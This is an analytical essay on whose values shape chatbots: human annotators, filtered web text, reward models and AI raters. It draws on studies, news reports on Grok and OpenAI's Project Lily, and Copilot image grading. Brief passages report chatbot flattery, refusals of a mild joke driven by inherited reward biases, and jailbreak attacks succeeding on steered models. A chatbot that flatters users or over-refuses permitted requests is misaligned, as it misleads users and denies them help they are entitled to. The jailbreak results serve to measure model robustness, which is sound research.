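Annotators might also pass on opinions about subjects they never labelled. Early evidence came from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which compared nine models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained without human feedback answered most like people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained with human feedback answered more like liberals and people with more education and money.

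Santurkar and colleagues noticed that this second group resembled the annotators described in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, many of whom were young and had degrees. One of OpenAI's models also gave President Biden an approval rating of about 99 per cent, the kind of exaggeration you would expect from the majority calculation. But the resemblance doesn't show that annotators were the cause, because OpenAI's guidelines, example answers and choice of prompts could all have moved the models in the same direction.

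Those models are long out of date, and later work makes the explanation look less likely. Nearly all of the 21 models in Meta's study had similar leanings, although they came from different companies, which presumably used different annotators. If annotators' opinions were the main influence, the models should have varied more, unless the companies all hired similar people.

A small test in 2025 came closer to isolating the annotators' contribution. The researchers trained four copies of a model with half a billion parameters, each on about 600 comparisons from PRISM participants in a different country: the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico. They left out conversations in which PRISM had asked people to discuss values or controversial subjects. They then asked the models questions from international opinion surveys to see whether each model's answers resembled public opinion in the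 country its training data came from.

Earlier experiments gave some reason to expect annotators' preferences to reach the finished model. A model trained to prefer owls passed this preference to another model through lists of numbers that had nothing to do with owls, but only when both models started from the same base model. Human annotators don't share a base model with the chatbot they are training, so the effect may not apply to them.

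The test found no reliable transfer of opinions from participants to models. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British models were each about 0.02 closer to opinion in their own country than to opinion in the other three. The Chilean model was about 0.03 further from opinion in its own country, and the Mexican model about 0.02 further. All these differences were within the margin of error. All four models were also closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican opinion, which would produce much the same pattern if the participants had made no difference. The model trained on British participants' comparisons matched Chilean opinion slightly better than the model trained on Chileans' comparisons did.

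The researchers did find slight differences in style. The American model used more colons and the British one more question marks. But a program that used 22 features of style to tell the two models' texts apart was right only 52.7 per cent of the time, and always guessing "American" would have been right 51.7 per cent of the time. Since PRISM participants held their own conversations, even these small differences might come from what people in each country talked about.

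The test used too small a model and too few comparisons to rule out a similar effect in a commercial chatbot. But it is some evidence against the idea that annotators' politics enter a model through every harmless answer they rate. People who worry about annotators' influence would do better to start with the subjects that annotators actually judge.

### What a reward model does with the labels

Some differences between annotators disappear before a company starts tuning its chatbot. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied how well a reward model learned from Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons by crowdworkers. They used two versions of a small reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, one trained with this dataset and one without it.

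The crowdworkers' labels clearly affected the reward model. The version trained without them scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than otherwise similar harmful text, while the version trained with them scored it 2.09 points higher. The share of comparisons in which the model gave the crowdworker's preferred answer the higher score rose from 57 to 74 per cent.

In the remaining 26 per cent of comparisons, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the crowdworker had rejected, even after training on the dataset. It had also done so before training in 18 per cent of all comparisons, while in the other 8 per cent it had originally scored the crowdworker's choice higher. Readers of the paper's abstract could think the 26 per cent covers only disputed comparisons, but it covers the whole dataset.

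Much of what Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance" may just be errors in the labels, although the term suggests that the reward model overrode people's values. Suppose crowdworkers share a standard and each label follows it 80 per cent of the time. A reward model that learned the standard perfectly would then correctly contradict 20 per cent of the labels. Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with its crowdworkers, so a reward model that matched every label would be suspect.

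Revel and colleagues had another model, GPT-4 Turbo, judge which answer in each pair was more helpful or harmless. It found no difference in 73 per cent of pairs, and when the researchers read some of the pairs, they often couldn't distinguish the answers either. When GPT-4 Turbo did pick one answer, its choice matched the crowdworker's in 86 per cent of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the crowdworker throughout, but in only 34 per cent of those where the reward model had disagreed throughout.

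This could mean that the crowdworkers made mistakes that both models detected, or that the models shared a standard some crowdworkers rejected. In the second case, training was removing a minority's values. Asking the same crowdworkers to judge the disputed pairs again would help distinguish careless mistakes from real preferences.

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) counted the values that appear in training data. Five researchers sorted 6,501 examples from Anthropic's dataset into seven categories, such as information seeking, civility and justice. They trained a program on these labels and used it to classify the rest of the dataset and two others. "Wisdom and knowledge" was the largest category in all three, with 34 per cent of the preferred answers in Anthropic's data, 67 per cent of a set of answers by GPT-4 and 78 per cent of a set from OpenAI's WebGPT project. Justice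 and rights was the smallest in all three, with less than 2 per cent.

Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on this data will handle questions of justice poorly. That could happen if there are too few examples to learn from, but the count is very weak evidence of annotators' values because it mostly reflects what the conversations were about. For example, a question about which branch of the American military has the most personnel counted as wisdom and knowledge.

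In Anthropic's dataset, wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84 per cent of the answers that crowdworkers chose and 33.71 per cent of those they rejected, and justice and rights made up 1.76 per cent of both. Since the two sets look almost the same, readers can't tell from the count which values the crowdworkers favoured. For the WebGPT data, the researchers looked at only one of the two answers in each pair and didn't consider which one annotators had preferred.

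A model can learn a lot from a small category of examples. If all the examples about slavery favour the answer that condemns it, the model may learn a firm rule. It is also risky to judge an annotator by a chosen answer alone, because the rejected answer may have been worse. In one seemingly bad choice that Obi and colleagues found, someone had preferred an answer that responded to a question about making society worse for women with a joke about renaming them "Wombo".

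### Did African annotators teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

The best-known claim about annotators' influence is that it explains why ChatGPT used the word "delve" unusually often. By April 2024, articles on the medical research site PubMed were using the word 10 to 100 times more than a few years earlier. Willison (2024) summarised a theory by the journalist Alex Hern, who pointed out that AI companies outsource annotation to countries such as Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary. If Nigerian annotators preferred answers that sounded like good formal writing to them, ChatGPT might have learned their vocabulary.

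Annotators' English could explain ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" only if the word is more common in their English, enough of them ranked ChatGPT's answers, they preferred answers with "delve" because they were used to it, and that preference survived training. There is little public evidence that annotators with this kind of English did the ranking. InstructGPT's annotators mostly lived outside Africa, Sama's workers in Kenya weren't ranking answers, and nobody outside OpenAI knows who ranked answers for the versions of ChatGPT that made "delve" famous.

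Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, tested the claim about dialect. They identified 21 words, including "delve", that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more common in scientific abstracts since 2020. They then looked for these words in collections of English from different countries and found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety. This counts against the claim, but most of the collections contain only about a million words, so if "delve" appeared five times in one and ten in another, the difference could easily be chance.

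Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts, one with some of the 21 words and one without. When an abstract used "delve" in its first sentence, participants preferred the other version about 58 per cent of the time. For the remaining abstracts, they had no clear preference. Participants may have disliked "delve" because ChatGPT's fame had taught them to associate it with AI. If so, an experiment in 2024 couldn't measure what annotators had thought of the word before ChatGPT's release.

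A follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared a base version of Llama with one trained further, including on preferences. Both versions continued the same scientific abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base version's text and 51.4 times in the other's, while the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. So these habits seem to arise after pre-training. The preference comparisons could be the cause, but so could the example answers that the further-trained version also learned from.

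Juzek and Ward then recruited 400 people, 90 per cent of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between pairs of abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words that the trained Llama favoured. They had removed any abstract containing "delve" or the other 20 words from their first study, so the experiment tests whether people prefer such vocabulary more generally. After they excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the remaining participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4 per cent of the time.

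The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, but it appears to test whether the preference differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50 per cent. The 52.4 per cent figure is only about 1.5 of that analysis's standard errors above 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

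If the preference is real, training could make it larger. In the simplified calculation with $\beta = 0.1$, a split of 52.4 to 47.6 becomes odds of about 2.6 to 1. That would noticeably change a model's style, but it is far less than an 80-fold increase in "nuanced". Participants also tended not to choose the abstracts that contained this word.

The experiment also provides no evidence that the preference has anything to do with Africa, because it had no comparison group from Britain or America. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that age or the task itself could explain it. Someone comparing two dense abstracts about an unfamiliar disease may take impressive vocabulary as a sign of quality, whatever country they come from. Nearly all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so younger annotators may have preferred words that were in fashion.

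To test the original theory properly, researchers would give the same answers to annotators in Nigeria, Kenya, Britain and the United States, with the same pay and time limits. They would then train a copy of the same model on each group's choices and count the words each copy used. If the Nigerian group's model used "delve" much more than the others, that would show the effect Hern proposed is possible. Researchers would still need OpenAI's records to show that it happened to ChatGPT.

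### Evidence that would settle the question

Much of this uncertainty exists because outsiders can't see the stages of a commercial model's training. They can see them for Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published its data and intermediate versions. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* describes a test of one Olmo 3 model after each stage, using 43,960 requests that each involved a choice between two values, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. The model's values changed most when it learned from example answers and from preference comparisons, and very little during the final reinforcement learning, which used tasks with checkable answers. The example answers made safety-related values more prominent, and the comparisons then made them less prominent.

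Olmo's developers relied largely on AI-generated comparisons, so these results don't measure the influence of human annotators. But the same method would work on a commercial chatbot if its developer kept copies from before and after each stage. The Olmo researchers also predicted how a dataset would change a model's values, and their predictions were similar whether they used 1 per cent of the data or all of it. The predictions were far from perfect, but an outside auditor might learn something useful from a small sample of a company's comparisons.

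Finding labels that match a model's behaviour isn't enough to show that they caused it. After its preference training, Olmo sometimes went along with a user's delusions. The researchers found one comparison in the data that favoured going along and another that favoured refusing. Someone who published only the first could make a convincing but possibly wrong case against whoever labelled it.

A company could get a much better answer with an experiment. It would recruit two groups of annotators who differ in relevant attitudes, such as how offensive they find jokes about minorities, and have both groups judge the same answers under the same guidelines. It would then take one version of its model from before preference training, train a separate copy on each group's labels with identical settings, and compare how often the copies refused a new set of requests.

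The company would also need to train copies on two random halves of the same group, and to repeat each training run several times, since models can differ by chance. If the copies from different groups differed no more than the copies from random halves, the annotators' values would have no measurable effect. The company could then repeat the experiment with looser or stricter guidelines. This would test the central claim of those who think annotators only apply a company's policy, that changing the rules affects refusals more than changing the people does.

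OpenAI's test of InstructGPT's reward models on left-out annotators doesn't settle this, because OpenAI didn't report tuning a separate chatbot for each group.

If a company doesn't want to run the experiment, it could disclose enough for others to estimate the result. Researchers would need to know how many comparisons came from people and how many from AI, where the people lived, which guidelines they followed and how the company combined their labels. They would also need access to the model from before and after it was trained on the comparisons, and a sample of the comparisons with a pseudonym for each annotator, to see whether particular people consistently disagreed with the rest. None of this requires naming the annotators or publishing users' conversations.

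## Do filtered text and AI raters matter more than annotators?

By the time annotators rank a model's answers, the model has already learned from a vast amount of text, and another model may do much of the ranking. If a model's values come mostly from that text or from AI raters, it matters less whom a company hires to annotate. The evidence suggests that the text gives a model lasting general leanings, while its refusals depend more on later training, which involves both people and AI raters.

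### Text that survives moderation and votes

A moderator who deletes a joke only keeps it out of later crawls. Common Crawl takes a new snapshot of the web roughly every month, and according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 41 snapshots from 2016 to 2019. A slur that a moderator removes within an hour will probably miss every snapshot, but a post that stays up for two months could easily get into one. Moderation therefore works best at keeping posts out of training data when users report them quickly. Few people would report a mild joke about a minority's cooking, and crawlers can still collect posts from forums with hardly any rules, such as 4chan.

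Votes can also determine what text a model is trained on. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. A later version of this collection supplied 22 per cent of GPT-3's training text. OpenAI also used the collection as an example of good text when it trained a classifier to choose pages from Common Crawl. This selection and the removal of duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Reddit users voted only to show that they found a link interesting or funny, but their votes influenced GPT-3 both through the collected pages and through the classifier.

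Quality filters don't remove harmful text the way a moderator would. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) describes filters trained to recognise pages like those on Wikipedia or in OpenWebText, a public recreation of OpenAI's Reddit collection. These filters left in most of the sentences that the researchers had classified as harmful. This may be because a fluent essay arguing that some group is inferior resembles other fluent essays.

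Much of the world's English never reaches these filters. In a sample of pages from C4, a widely used collection of web text, Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3 per cent were hosted on computers in the United States. India had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States. Nigeria, which has tens of millions of English speakers, had 0.03 per cent as many. These figures exaggerate the gap, because a Nigerian newspaper may rent space on an American computer. But if few pages come from Nigeria, hiring Nigerian annotators to rank answers won't make up for the text missing from the model's training data.

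### Whose text a word list removes

Google's researchers made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. The list was originally used to keep these words out of a search engine's suggested searches. It included slurs, but also words such as "sex".

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without this step. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents, which was 8 per cent of the documents but 21 per cent of the text. The removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the others, probably because a long document has more chances to contain a word on the list. The researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents by subject, and only 31 per cent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine,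 science, law or politics.

The list also removed some people's English much more often than other people's. Dodge and colleagues used a program trained on tweets to estimate which variety of English each document was in:

| Variety of English | Documents removed by the word list |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The filter would also have removed a page that quoted a slur to object to it, but kept the joke about a minority's cooking. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race. Most of the removed pages that mentioned lesbians or gay people were sexual or offensive, but in a sample of 50 such pages, 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither.

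The 42 per cent figure is less certain than it looks, because the program often misclassified other text as African American English. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers checked texts from C4 that the program had put in this category. They found identifiable features of the dialect in 45 per cent of the texts it had classified with the least confidence, but in only 23 per cent of those it had classified with the most. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names, so part of what the word list removed was spam.

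There was also little of this English for the word list to remove. By the program's count, the dialect made up 0.11 per cent of documents before the list was applied and 0.07 per cent afterwards. Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, since everyday speech in the dialect is rare online. Adding more text might not help, because the annotators judged that 51 per cent of the C4 texts with features of the dialect probably didn't come from native speakers. Some were advertisements in which a company had imitated the dialect.

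Many developers have since started using classifiers alongside their word lists, and the classifiers can have a similar bias. Deas and colleagues tested 16 newer filters that score text for language, toxicity or quality, and 13 gave African American English lower scores on average than mainstream white English. These averages don't show how many documents a developer would lose, because that depends on the cut-off the developer sets.

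### How annotators' labels get into the filters

The bias in toxicity classifiers comes partly from annotators. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, explain that crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. A classifier trained on their labels repeats the mistake. So annotators also influence language models through filtered text, though these annotators may have labelled comments years earlier for a different company.

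Xu and colleagues tested how such labels affect a language model. They used four methods to make GPT-2 less toxic, all of which relied on the same set of labelled comments. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With one method, perplexity doubled on harmless tweets in white-aligned English but rose more than fourfold on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities using words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

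The result for dialect is more convincing, because the researchers compared tweets with the same meaning in both kinds of English. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American versions, and the ratio rose to nearly 400 as the researchers increased the strength of one method. Few developers would release a model in that state, but the gap also grew at milder settings. Crowdworkers who compared the models' continuations of tweets found that the less toxic models strayed from the topic more often when the tweet was in African American English.

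These methods altered a finished model or its outputs, whereas developers filter text before training, and the model, GPT-2, is now very old. But the mechanism doesn't depend on GPT-2, because a developer who uses labels of this kind to clean a corpus would remove harmless text in the dialect along with the insults.

More recent evidence for the same pattern has a serious weakness. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters and three guardrails, models that check requests or answers for harm. A sexual word list flagged 76.8 per cent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. Llama-Guard, Meta's guardrail, flagged 38.1 and 21.5 per cent respectively. The researchers conclude that these systems erase marginalised groups.

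But these rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Suppose filters flag ten of every thousand sentences about each group, so both groups lose the same share of text. If the flagged sentences about transgender people are mostly sexual and those about the other group are mostly violent, the sexual word list will have a much higher rate for transgender people. The rates show which filters flagged these sentences, but they don't show that mentioning a transgender person makes a sentence more likely to be removed.

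Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so filters probably do better on ordinary text. The students wanted to remove 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities, but to keep 22 others, including an advertisement for call girls, because removing them would make sex workers less visible. If people replaced the filter, they would disagree about what to remove, as annotators disagree about a chatbot's answers.

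### Removing toxic text or leaving it in

Several recent studies find that removing toxic text makes a model less toxic. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) cleans the text before training, which substantially reduces toxicity but makes the model's writing slightly worse. Heavy cleaning can also weaken sarcasm and emotion. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) traces toxic behaviour to particular words in the training text and reduces their effect during training. It reports up to three times less toxicity than methods such as direct preference optimisation, and it uses no human comparisons.

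Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found that toxic text can also help. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same amount of text from C4 and added different amounts from 4chan. They then measured how toxic the models' writing was, before and after later training meant to improve it. These are the scores on one standard set of prompts, where 100 is the most toxic:

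| Text the model read first | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 38.9 |
| C4 with 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic at first but less toxic in the end. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on little toxic text doesn't represent toxicity as a distinct idea, so later training can't suppress it without disturbing other things. In support of this, simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal states of models trained on 4chan text. The benefit shrank when the researchers added much more than 10 per cent 4chan text.

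They also tried steering, which shifts some of a model's internal signals away from toxicity as it writes. Weak steering lowered the score to 36.3 for the clean model and 16.3 for the other, and barely reduced their ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering lowered the second model's score to 2.6 but made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the weak setting gives a fairer comparison. The researchers also tested whether people could trick the steered models into giving harmful answers. The attacks worked on 46 per cent of prompts with the clean model and 38.5 per cent with the other, but with only 200 prompts the difference could easily be due to chance.

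Results from a model with a billion parameters may not apply to a commercial chatbot, and the researchers trained each version only twice. Human judgements also enter the experiment through the toxicity scores, which come from Perspective, a classifier trained on people's labels. "Less toxic" therefore means less like the comments those people labelled toxic.

The studies conflict less than they seem to. A developer who releases a base model without further training should probably remove toxic text, but one who plans to train the model further may do better to keep some, since removing it all could also remove something useful. Developers can also add text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than removing discussions of badly behaved ones did. It still describes a use for filtering, since other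 research found that removing documents on a technical subject can keep a model from learning about it.

### Leanings that outlast the comparisons

A reward model is supposed to represent what annotators prefer, but it starts out as a language model that already has biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much these biases remain. They gave ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

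Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "success" and "freedom". One developer trained a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same comparisons, and the Gemma version ranked "Love" highest while the Llama version ranked "Freedom" highest. The same difference appeared in Gemma and Llama models before anyone had trained them to follow instructions. Annotators therefore can't be its only source, though this finding doesn't show which text or training choice produced it.

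The researchers then trained their own reward models on small versions of Gemma and Llama, using the same comparisons and settings. The gap between the Gemma and Llama models was widest at the start and narrowed during training. With about 77,000 comparisons, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and never closed. With about 100,000 or more from another dataset, it largely disappeared. But reward models built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

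Another pair of reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings, so this isn't good evidence that ordinary training would leave such a difference with that much data. Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices has about 160,000 comparisons, enough to remove the gap between Gemma and Llama if the result carries over. A smaller company that collects 20,000 comparisons can expect its choice of base model to still influence its reward model.

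In the simplified calculation for tuning, an inherited leaning can affect both the reward gap and the original model's odds of refusing. Suppose annotators are evenly split between refusing and telling the mild joke, but the reward model has inherited a preference for refusing worth 0.1 in reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, this changes the odds of refusing from even to $e^{0.1/0.1}$, or about 2.7 to 1. If the original model was also twice as likely to refuse as to joke, the odds become about 5.4 to 1, and the chatbot would refuse 84 per cent of the time even though its annotators had no preference.

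Christian and colleagues didn't measure refusals, and a preference for the word "freedom" may have little to do with whether a chatbot tells a joke. One-word answers are also an unusual test, although earlier work on longer answers found similar patterns. But the study helps explain why SEAL's reward model often still contradicted crowdworkers' choices after training on them. It also fits the finding that models from many companies lean towards secular values, since the companies train them on much of the same web text.

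### Grok's politics

Elon Musk has publicly tried to change Grok's leanings. In 2025 a user asked the chatbot to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to fix this by the next morning, and the answer became "low fertility rates", according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

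The New York Times tested whether such changes formed a pattern. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under different system prompts that xAI had used over time. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt but named the left under a July prompt that told it to be "politically incorrect".

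By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData. If that means 22 answers moved right and 14 left, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven about one time in four. The division by subject is better evidence than the count, because random variation wouldn't normally move economic answers one way and social answers the other.

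The reporters varied the system prompt, so their test reveals little about how the tutors whom xAI told to look out for "woke ideology" affected Grok. It does show that a company can change many political answers within days without new labels. It also shows that a prompt has limits, because an instruction to be politically incorrect doesn't specify a position on abortion. Grok's position had to come from its earlier training, whether on web text, example answers or comparisons.

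A version of Grok without these prompts, which xAI sells to businesses, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The resemblance could come from similar training text, similar annotators, or training on other chatbots' answers.

### How constitutional AI works

AI raters could replace annotators more directly than text does, because they do the same job. Anthropic's constitutional AI is the best-known way of using them. In the original version, from December 2022, it works as follows:

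1. People and a language model write requests meant to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for a degrading joke about a minority. A model trained only to be helpful answers them, and often goes along with the request.
2. The developers show the model its own answer with a principle picked at random from the constitution. The model criticises the answer in the light of that principle and rewrites it. It does this several times with different principles.
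3. The developers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two new answers to each request. An AI rater reads both with another principle and judges which fits it better. The developers use the rater's probabilities as labels, so a close call can count as 60 to 40.
5. The developers combine these comparisons with human ones, train a reward model on the mixture, and tune the chatbot with reinforcement learning in the usual way.

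The rewriting could turn the degrading joke into a mild joke or a refusal, depending on the principle. A principle of giving the least offensive answer favours the refusal, while one against preaching may favour the mild joke. AI raters therefore have the same difficulty with vague rules as annotators do, but they can judge everything again by the next day if a developer changes a principle.

Human judgement remained in several places. Anthropic's researchers wrote or chose the 16 principles in a way they described as fairly ad hoc. People also wrote some of the requests, and crowdworkers' choices had taught the original model to be helpful. People made about 135,000 of the comparisons in the final mixture, or 43 per cent, all of them about helpfulness. An AI made the remaining 183,000 or so, which covered harmlessness. People therefore influenced refusals through the principles and through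 their preference for helpful answers.

AI raters also reflect particular values. The guardrails that Stranisci and colleagues tested are simple AI raters, and they often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and a guardrail called MD-Judge scored 0.60 with each other, but only 0.30 and 0.34 with Llama-Guard. In text that no filter had flagged, more than two-thirds of Llama-Guard's objections concerned privacy or intellectual property, which feature heavily in Meta's rules, while nearly a quarter of Qwen3Guard's concerned politically sensitive subjects. A developer who picks an AI rater is also picking somebody's rules and training data, much as it would by hiring annotators another company had trained.

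An AI rater can fill two of the roles Coyne describes, by extending its designers' judgement or providing evidence. It can't represent the public, because it isn't part of the population. The Collective Constitutional AI project partly avoids this problem by letting the public write the principles, although an AI rater still applies them.

### What developers disclose

Developers now publish much more about their rules than about who applies them. In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, in which a reasoning model learns the text of OpenAI's safety rules. A second model that can see the rules scores its answers, so this part of the training needs no answers written or labelled by people. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude and said that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

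These accounts show that AI raters do an important part of the work at both companies, including work on refusals. Unlike Anthropic's 2022 paper, the accounts don't give the AI raters' share of that work.

### Project Lily

The hundreds of reviewers on OpenAI's Project Lily are good evidence that the process still involves many people, though these papers alone might give the opposite impression. Internal documents that Cox saw in September 2026 show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. Their guide describes an excellent answer as one that understands what the user wants, gives accurate help and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

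It makes sense to use people for this, because a company can give an AI rater a rule against flattery, but someone has to notice when a particular compliment is too much. An AI rater that learned from users who liked compliments may share the fault the company wants to correct. The contractors also see what people really ask, and some users seem to have expected nobody else to read their conversations. OpenAI first runs the conversations through a program that removes personal information, but acknowledges that the program sometimes misses some.

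Project Lily is one of several such projects, and one internal document refers to more than 10,000 contractors across projects for OpenAI. The company probably wouldn't pay that many people if their judgements made no difference, but the number doesn't show how much difference they make. For example, the contractors might be correcting ChatGPT's tone while AI raters handle most refusals.

Some of the contractors have been using AI to do the work. One told Cox that this was "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP", and that many of the thousands of workers had been caught. Another, who lost the job for it, said they had "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Mercor, a company that hires contractors for OpenAI's projects, said it forbids the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches.

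Catching them is difficult. The contractors who check other people's work look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They may not use AI-detection programs, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or tell a worker what made them suspicious. These checks would probably miss a careful cheat who rewrites the chatbot's critique and waits ten minutes, and they might wrongly flag a polished writer who likes dashes.

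So even OpenAI may not know how many of its supposedly human judgements come from chatbots. These undisclosed AI judgements are a bigger problem than the same number of openly AI-generated ones, because a developer can choose an AI rater, give it the rules and check its errors, but has no such control over a chatbot that a contractor uses without telling it. If contractors use ChatGPT to review ChatGPT's answers, they may approve the habits they were hired to correct.

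One contractor who had worked for various AI companies said they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst, but doubted that it mattered when hundreds of others were rating too. That doubt is probably justified. If one annotator in ten always chose the opposite of their honest choice, a 70 to 30 majority for refusing the joke would fall only to 66 to 34. Contractors who use the same chatbot are more worrying, because their mistakes all skew the ratings in the same direction.

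### What would settle the shares

The number of comparisons that people and an AI rater each label doesn't show how much each source matters. If both would choose the same answer in 95 per cent of cases, only the other 5 per cent can make the resulting models differ. Those cases could be near-ties between two bland answers, or most of the jokes about religion. A company that has both kinds of label for the same answers could publish how often they disagree on each subject.

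The next step would be to train models that differ in only one respect at a time. Researchers could prepare filtered and unfiltered versions of the web text and two sets of written rules, and have either people or an AI rater apply the rules to each model's answers. Combining these options gives eight models, which would all receive the same new requests. This is feasible on a small scale, since each of the models in the 4chan experiment took less than 12 hours to train on 16 chips.

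The effects of training text and preference training might not divide into separate shares. In the 4chan experiment, preference training lowered toxicity by 2.5 points in the model trained on clean text and by 22 points in the model trained on text that included 4chan. Adding 4chan raised toxicity by 8 points when measured before preference training, but lowered it by 11 points when measured afterwards. Because the effect of each depends on the other, we can't attribute a fixed percentage of a model's toxicity to its text from these results. If refusals work the same way, the useful question for a company is how much changing its raters would matter given the text it already uses.

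The experiment would also need labels that humans had made themselves. A company could randomly assign some contractors to work in an office without access to a chatbot and others to work from home as usual, then compare both groups' labels with a popular chatbot's. Suppose the office group agrees with the chatbot 75 per cent of the time and the home group 80 per cent. If contractors who cheat simply copy the chatbot, copying every label would raise agreement by 25 percentage points, from 75 to 100 per cent. The home group's 5-point increase would therefore mean that the chatbot made about a fifth of that group's judgements.

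## Who answers for the outputs that annotators approve?

Annotators who secretly copy a chatbot's ratings are clearly breaking the rules, but it's harder to say what honest annotators are responsible for when they follow the rules and approve something harmful. The clearest recent case, which involves images rather than text, shows how grading an output can conflict with moderating it.

### Grading Copilot's image edits

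*Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents about contractors who grade image edits by Microsoft's Copilot. A contractor saw a user's request, the uploaded picture and two edited versions, and picked the better one. TechSpot's *Report finds that Microsoft Copilot's human reviewers can see users' uploaded photos* (2026) lists the four criteria: whether Copilot had made the requested change, left the rest of the picture alone, avoided visible defects and produced a good image overall. The criteria do not cover whether Copilot should have made the edit.

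The contractors were hired to judge the quality of image edits, not to flag unsafe content. That is fine when an edit adds a cup to a table, but they also graded edits that shortened a woman's skirt or enlarged her breasts. One request was for a picture of the singer Ariana Grande with anorexia, and another seemed meant to produce a suggestive image of a group of young girls. One contractor complained of having to focus on which model had "generated the appropriate bust size". Another, who had come across eight upskirt photos, asked for a way to flag unsafe content.

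Bot Mutiny's *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026) gives Microsoft's whole reply. A spokesperson told 404 Media, which published Cox's report, that the company uses customer data as its terms of use describe, "including to improve our products and enforce our code of conduct". So a separate team may already have dealt with some of these users. But the spokesperson didn't explain why such requests reached people who were only grading quality, or what happened when those people objected.

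### Endorsing an output and helping to produce it

An annotator who picks the better of two sexualised edits doesn't endorse either, because the comparison records only which edit is better, not whether either is acceptable. Anthropic's early crowdworkers clearly weren't approving the replies they chose when they picked the more harmful of two so that researchers could train the model to avoid it.

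It is less clear whether the contractor helps to produce such images. The two edits already exist, but the rating may affect later ones. If Microsoft trains Copilot on these choices, the model could get better at shortening skirts. It might also learn to prefer the edit closest to the request, which would make it less likely to leave the picture alone. If Microsoft used the same ratings to find requests to block, they would have the opposite effect. The phrase "improve our products" could cover all of these uses, and a contractor can't tell which is happening.

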